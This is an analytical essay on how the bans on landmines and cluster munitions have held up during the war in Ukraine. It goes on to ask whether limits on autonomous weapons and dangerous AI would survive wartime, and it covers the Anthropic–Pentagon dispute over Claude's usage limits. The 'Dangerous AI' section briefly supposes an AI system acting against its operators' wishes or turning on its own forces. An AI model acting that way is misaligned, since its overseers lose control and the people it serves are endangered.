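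Rosert's hopeful prediction depended on no important government disputing the ban itself. A state that leaves the treaty in peacetime so that it can stock the weapon is disputing the ban, even if it expresses regret.

Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention during the war, so it tried to suspend the treaty instead. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) contains its one-sentence notice, which took effect on 17 July 2025 and relied on the general law of treaties. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) urged the other members to declare that the convention permits no suspension. They did so in December, but had no means of making Ukraine comply. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland also lodged formal objections, according to Norwegian People’s Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The objections from Norway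 and Belgium deserve more weight than a routine statement would, because both were supplying Ukraine with weapons at the time and criticising it was awkward for them.

### What the remaining members have upheld

Oslo's members have a better record. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Monitor's 2026 findings, 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, some 1.49 million munitions, and no member has declared stocks left to destroy. Without those stocks, returning to the weapon would be slow and expensive. But no Oslo member has faced an invasion on the scale of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, during which Ukraine used mines despite being a member of Ottawa.

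The treaties have also gained members. South Sudan joined Oslo within a month of the first American shipment and Vanuatu joined in September 2025, so the treaty now has 112 parties. Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined Ottawa in 2025 (Norwegian People's Aid, 2025). The Pacific island states were unlikely ever to want the weapons they gave up. South Sudan's decision means the most, because either it or Uganda used cluster munitions in South Sudan after the Oslo treaty took effect, though both deny it.

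In December 2025, 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting Oslo, including 25 that were not parties to the treaty. This is good evidence that the norm still has support among states that haven't joined, although a government gives up very little by voting for the resolution. Conduct outside the treaty is less encouraging. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Thailand used cluster munitions in Cambodia and Iran used them in Israel, while Myanmar, Russia and Ukraine continued to use them in their own wars. The Monitor also found new production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania.

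### From a difficult decision to a routine notice

Only Russia and the United States voted against that resolution, which Washington had never opposed before. The United States also reopened its landmine policy in a memo of 2 December 2025, though the memo's importance depends on the final policy. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, and the Monitor found evidence that the United States intends to resume its own production. These plans are a serious sign that the stigma is eroding, because the United States had been without a producer since Textron left the business. The plans may still comply with the Pentagon's 2017 safety rule for new purchases.

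The munitions in the latest proposed transfer are much older. On 3 August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass US-made cluster munitions to Ukraine. They had been in Turkish stockpiles for decades, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). One notice lists 47,000 artillery shells and 2,524 rockets (Congressional Record, 2026), and a separate notice adds 70 ATACMS missiles (Congressional Record, 2026). Based on the figures for each type in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* (Nazli, 2026), the consignment contains just over 10 million submunitions, 8.46 million of them in the artillery shells. At the historic dud rate of 6 to 14 percent, the shells alone would leave between about 508,000 and 1.18 million duds.

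In 2023 Biden said he had needed persuading, and Sullivan talked at length about the danger to civilians. In 2026 the State Department called the transfer "consistent with U.S. security assistance objectives" and listed human rights and arms control among the factors it had considered. It explained that Türkiye wanted to reduce its inventory of older weapons and that Ukraine wanted more firepower. The published notices contain nothing about dud rates, clearance or Ukrainian promises.

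Some of this contrast comes from the type of document. Sullivan was answering reporters, while arms notices are written in stock phrases, and a notice about ordinary shells for Norway in the same issue of the Congressional Record has much the same tone. It is fairer to compare the 2026 notices with the State Department's 2024 memoranda, in which the department had already stopped treating cluster munitions as a mere substitute for scarce shells. Even so, the department observed in the new notices that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Ukraine had ATACMS missiles because the United States had sent them, so the earlier exception had become part of the case for the next transfer.

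Türkiye had previously said it would not transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026). Nazli, citing the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, reports that officials usually split sensitive shipments into batches too small to require a notice, and that this deal became public only through a blunder. The preference for secrecy may show some embarrassment about the weapon, but Türkiye also had to consider Russia, which demanded that it stop the transfer. One of the intermediaries is a company from Bulgaria, which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the deal could also test a member's compliance.

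Congress let the period for objections pass without formal opposition. In 2023, by contrast, 147 House members had voted to ban transfers to Ukraine. Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said in late August that negotiations were continuing, so the deal was still unfinished in early September.

### How much did the transfers cause?

The best evidence that the transfers influenced another government comes from Lithuania. Its defence minister, Arvydas Anušauskas, proposed leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions in August 2023, a few weeks after the first American cluster shells reached Ukraine. LRT's *Lithuanian defence minister doubles down on quitting cluster munitions ban* reported the proposal in the context of the controversy over the American decision. In January 2024 the broadcaster carried a news agency report, *Lithuanian institutions give ‘positive vibe’ about withdrawing from cluster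 munition treaty*, that the American decision had "prompted" the move.

Those were the journalists' words. Anušauskas himself argued that Russia used the weapons and that Lithuania was the only member on Russia's border, though Norway is also a member and borders Russia. He also claimed, wrongly, that the treaty kept Lithuanian troops from training to clear cluster munitions. The Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* explains that Oslo lets members acquire some for that purpose. His successor, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, called the exit "a project of ten years" and said officials had recognised their mistake by 2016. Kasčiūnas had an interest in making a quick decision look well considered. But in September 2023 the State Defence Council, which includes the president and senior ministers, had declined to take up the proposal, and the president's office feared it would harm the country's prestige.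 The American transfer therefore seems to have started the debate but not to have been enough to decide it.

Lithuania's official papers never mention the transfers. The government's explanatory note to parliament, *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymo „Dėl Konvencijos dėl kasetinių šaudmenų denonsavimo“ projekto aiškinamasis raštas*, concentrates on Russia and lists the United States among the allies outside the treaty. It also argues that the war had shown how hard it is to supply enough ordinary ammunition, and that cluster munitions could cut ammunition costs by almost half. Sullivan had made a similar argument, citing the shell shortage. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the president promised to buy modern types that leave fewer duds, much as Washington had defended its own shells by citing their reliability. Lithuania could have arrived at both arguments on its own, but the United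 States had already made them respectable.

The link between the transfers and the five exits from the mine ban is weaker. Verdirame and colleagues date Latvia's debate about leaving to January 2024, ten months before the United States approved the mines, and Lithuanians were discussing it by that summer. Finland's defence minister raised the idea a month after the American decision, but he cited the threat from Russia. None of the five withdrawal notices mentions American transfers.

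The transfers could still have had an effect that no government acknowledged. The spoileralerts blog post *Withdrawal symptoms* observes that calls to leave the treaties rest on the same claim, that mines and cluster munitions have worked for Ukraine. Much of the experience behind that claim involves weapons Washington supplied. Verdirame and colleagues make the connection openly, crediting old American cluster munitions with an "enormous battlefield effect".

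The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the suspension, that Ukraine wanted the same freedom to use mines as Russia. The Ukrainian broadcaster prm.ua reported that suspension might also make it possible to get military aid from countries outside the treaty. The United States, one such country, had already supplied Ukraine with mines, which may have made suspension more attractive.

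American policy had changed direction several times before 2023, and Trump's first administration had loosened it on both weapons. The vote and the memo of December 2025 came after Trump returned to office, and they look more like another of those reversals than a result of the transfers. But the Biden administration sent mines abroad, which Trump's first administration had never done, and it did so two years after promising not to. A later president who wants to send them can now cite a predecessor who accepted most of the ban.

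## Would limits on autonomous weapons or dangerous AI hold in wartime?

Campaigners have held up the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Bonnie Docherty did so in Just Security (2023), on the fifteenth anniversary of the Oslo Convention. She cited NATO states' refusal of Ukraine's request for cluster munitions as a sign that the stigma worked. The United States agreed to the request about six weeks after her article appeared.

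Docherty was mainly interested in how the Oslo states had negotiated. Talks on cluster munitions began and stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum where any one state can block a decision. The governments that wanted a ban then negotiated separately. They agreed on the goal before they started, gave themselves less than two years, allowed votes, and admitted campaigners and survivors. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) had already recommended this route for autonomous weapons, also citing the mine ban and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. A treaty made this way can be strict because reluctant powers cannot weaken the text, but it can then influence those powers only through stigma. The transfers to Ukraine are therefore relevant to a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though the weapons are very different.

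### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 but still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The latest attempt, a review conference in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great power, led a push for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But all 128 parties have a veto. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

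Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the week. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the negotiating and the prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. After five years of talks, "an instrument" has replaced the "possible measures" that the same forum told its experts to "elaborate, by consensus" in 2021.

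Like Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules, two EU diplomats told Politico (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Britain belongs to the Oslo Convention, so a government can accept the stigma against cluster munitions without extending it to autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to make it elsewhere.

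Voluntary promises have not done much better. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not. The United States had also opposed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI after voting for a similar one in 2024, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records. The United States objected that the text could lead towards global governance of military AI.

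### Two readings of the transfers

The pessimistic reading of what happened in Ukraine is that governments abandon a limit once they believe they need a weapon and see a rival using it. Officials already reason this way about AI. According to BTW Media, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called restraint in military AI a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries support restraint in principle but fear being at a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that regulation would mostly handicap the United States, because China has a history of taking the benefits of agreements and avoiding enforcement. Poland made much the same complaint about mines when it left the Ottawa Convention.

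Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in the laws of war, thinks the timing of a ban matters most. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), she argues that states regulated mines too late, when armies already depended on them, and she cites the 2025 moves to leave the mine ban as a sign that such late rules are fragile. She contrasts them with the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used the weapon in war. The laser ban is a rather easy case, though, because it has never faced the kind of pressure that the war in Ukraine put on the cluster munitions ban. It left armies free to use lasers for range-finding and aiming, and no country has claimed that it would lose a war without blinding lasers.

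On the optimistic reading, a norm may not stop a country fighting for its existence, but it still makes governments act later, attach conditions and explain themselves. The American record on cluster munitions supports this, at least for 2023. A delay of several months could be very useful when a technology changes quickly, but the speed of change would also put an army under more pressure not to accept a delay.

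A norm on autonomous weapons might also fail to have the same effect because violations could be harder to see. Sending the cluster munitions took a formal request, a presidential determination, notices to Congress and shipments across allied territory, so the US government had to defend its decision. An army could let its drones attack without human approval by changing their software. Nothing would cross a border, and people outside the army might not know about the decision and so could not criticise it.

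### The arguments for Ukraine, applied to AI

Docherty wrote before the transfers, and Nunn discusses countries leaving the mine ban but doesn't mention the American shipments. Neither applies to AI the reasons Washington gave for arming Ukraine, so most of that comparison is inference, though other writers have made parts of it.

Of the reasons given for the transfers to Ukraine, shortage is the easiest to apply to autonomous weapons. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that these weapons could make up for a lack of front-line soldiers and keep working where the radio link to an operator fails. Blanchard is explaining their appeal and does not offer this as a reason to permit them, but a government at war could easily do so.

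A government would have more trouble presenting autonomous weapons as a stopgap. Sullivan's "bridge" had a foreseeable end because American factories could in principle end the shell shortage, even if the transfers continued after that. Autonomous weapons would respond to a shortage of soldiers, which factories can't end, and to radio jamming, which an enemy has no reason to stop. They would also be hard to withdraw. Nunn observes that crews can map and clear a minefield, whereas algorithmic targeting methods spread through software, military doctrine and purchasing.

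Several sources, including Brekelmans and NIPP, argue directly that a rival's use of a weapon justifies using it too, but this argument is weaker for AI than for cluster munitions. Sullivan's version depended on the fact that Russian submunitions had already contaminated the land. Russia's use of autonomous drones would not make Ukrainian ones less dangerous to civilians, which leaves only the claim that one side may do what the other does, and Sullivan disowned that claim. Rival use would also be harder to prove. Russia's cluster munitions left clear evidence on the ground, while a government could accuse a rival of using autonomous weapons on little more than suspicion.

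Ukraine's consent mattered because Ukrainians would have to live with the duds. It would matter in the same way if Ukraine used autonomous weapons on its own land. But it could not cover a weapon sent into another country, still less an AI system whose failure might spread to countries whose governments had not agreed to its use.

The claim that a human supervises an autonomous weapon is a safety claim, like an advertised dud rate for cluster munitions, but it is harder to check. Human Rights Watch reports that at a CCW meeting in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties and ensure human control. Russia added that machines do not panic. Investigators can compare an advertised dud rate with the remnants of a battle, but there is no agreed measure of human control. An operator who approves each target after a two-second glance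 would satisfy a rule that only requires a human decision.

Campaigners have tried to close that gap. The version of "meaningful human control" that Docherty supports requires a weapon to be understandable and predictable, and to operate only within a limited area and time. This resembles the Oslo Convention's test for exempt weapons, which is also based on how a weapon works. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, goes further. She told NPR that better technology cannot remove the ethical objection to letting an algorithm decide who dies, which would mean that a low error rate does not answer it.

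### Where the analogy is weak

Autonomous weapons may be more useful in battle than mines or cluster munitions. Blanchard lists greater reach, speed and persistence among their advantages, and notes that cheap ones are easy to replace. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* argues, more hopefully, that negotiating a ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived value. Its examples are mines and cluster bombs, which armies once thought indispensable but most countries came to reject. The example of mines is weaker now that five of Russia's neighbours have decided they want to be able to use them again.

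It is also unclear whether states can still act before armies adopt the weapons. Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the war in Ukraine. NPR reported in November 2026 that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the ground robots in Ukraine as firmly under human control. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since states have never fully agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If Blanchard is right, states have already missed the moment Nunn recommends for acting, and a treaty would have to ban weapons that soldiers already use.

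The disagreement gives some idea of how hard a ban would be to verify. A cluster munition leaves casings and duds for investigators to find, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. Any proof would be in software and records that the army controls. Nunn suggests requiring armies to keep logs and share information about what they used and where. That would help after a war, or with a cooperative government, but a state that had broken the rules would have a strong reason to withhold the logs.

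The stigma against autonomous weapons is also less settled. Newswav describes a continuing consensus against using fully autonomous weapons, but governments cannot define them. Ploughshares notes that most weapons bans came only after states saw what the weapons did to people, and that campaigners struggle when the harm from a new technology is less tangible. A wound looks the same whether a person or a machine made the decision. According to the UN, drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but people still directed these semi-autonomous weapons, so even suffering on that scale does not show the public what full autonomy would add.

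### Dangerous AI

The analogy changes again for AI that is dangerous in itself, meaning a system powerful enough to cause mass harm through misuse or by acting against its operators' wishes. An army that respects the stigma against mines and cluster munitions gives up an advantage to protect civilians. A government that expected an AI system to turn against its own forces, or to fail disastrously at home, would have a selfish reason to hold back. On a smaller scale, American commanders in 1991 were reluctant to scatter mines near their own troops, without campaigners having to persuade them.

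This inference supports optimism only if the government believes in the danger and fears it more than the enemy. A leader who expects to lose the war within months may accept a risk of disaster in a few years, or even a considerable risk of disaster now. Self-interest is therefore more likely to stop governments from using systems that are obviously unreliable than one that seems reliable and wins battles.

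Limits on developing a system should also survive a war better than limits on using one. The United States could send cluster munitions as soon as it decided to because it had kept its stocks, while most Oslo members had none left. Similarly, a government that has trained a dangerous AI system can break a promise not to use it almost immediately, while one that has never built it would first need time, computing power and skilled people.

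But development is much harder to limit for AI than for shells. Ploughshares calls the new technologies "omni-use" because civilians, companies and armies can all use them. A country can close a cluster bomb factory without affecting the rest of its economy, but restricting the training of powerful AI also restricts commercial products. If it allows those products, an army may be able to adapt one once a war starts. The rival argument would also apply in peacetime, since a government that suspects secret development elsewhere will not wait for a war before starting its own.

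### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies, like states, can set limits. Textron did so when it gave up cluster bombs, but its decision was in line with the US government, which was already holding up sales. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep two limits that the US government opposed.

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which is based on the appeals court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused the day before. The administration then designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. It also ordered every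 federal agency to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

A customer's promise to a supplier to stay within the law rules out only what the law forbids, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons. The general rules of war would still have applied, including the duty to spare civilians, but Anthropic's specific ban would have been removed.

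The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who controls a tool that soldiers depend on. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and the model itself. He also doubted whether the company would keep its software working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a secret operation abroad. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change its product after delivery, which a shell manufacturer cannot do. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In its California lawsuit, it claimed that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing, and that the principle affected every federal contractor whose views the government disliked, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

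The courts have disagreed, partly because the government used two different laws. In August the California court set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to stop it functioning, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deceit, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's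 demands or risk the same label.

The court had already considered war in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". A supplier can expect little protection from such a court during a war, when limits on autonomous weapons would matter most. At a later hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Doubts about AI's predictability could be a reason to keep it out of weapons, but here they helped the government exclude a supplier that had insisted on limits.

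The case is good evidence that a state will punish a supplier for restricting it, but weaker evidence that military need overrides such limits. The reasons Michael gave concern control over Claude, not a battle that the United States could win only with autonomous weapons. Anthropic also kept its terms despite the punishment, though this withholds only its own model, and the Pentagon can look for another company.

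Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court agrees to a rehearing, the designation it upheld in September stays in force.
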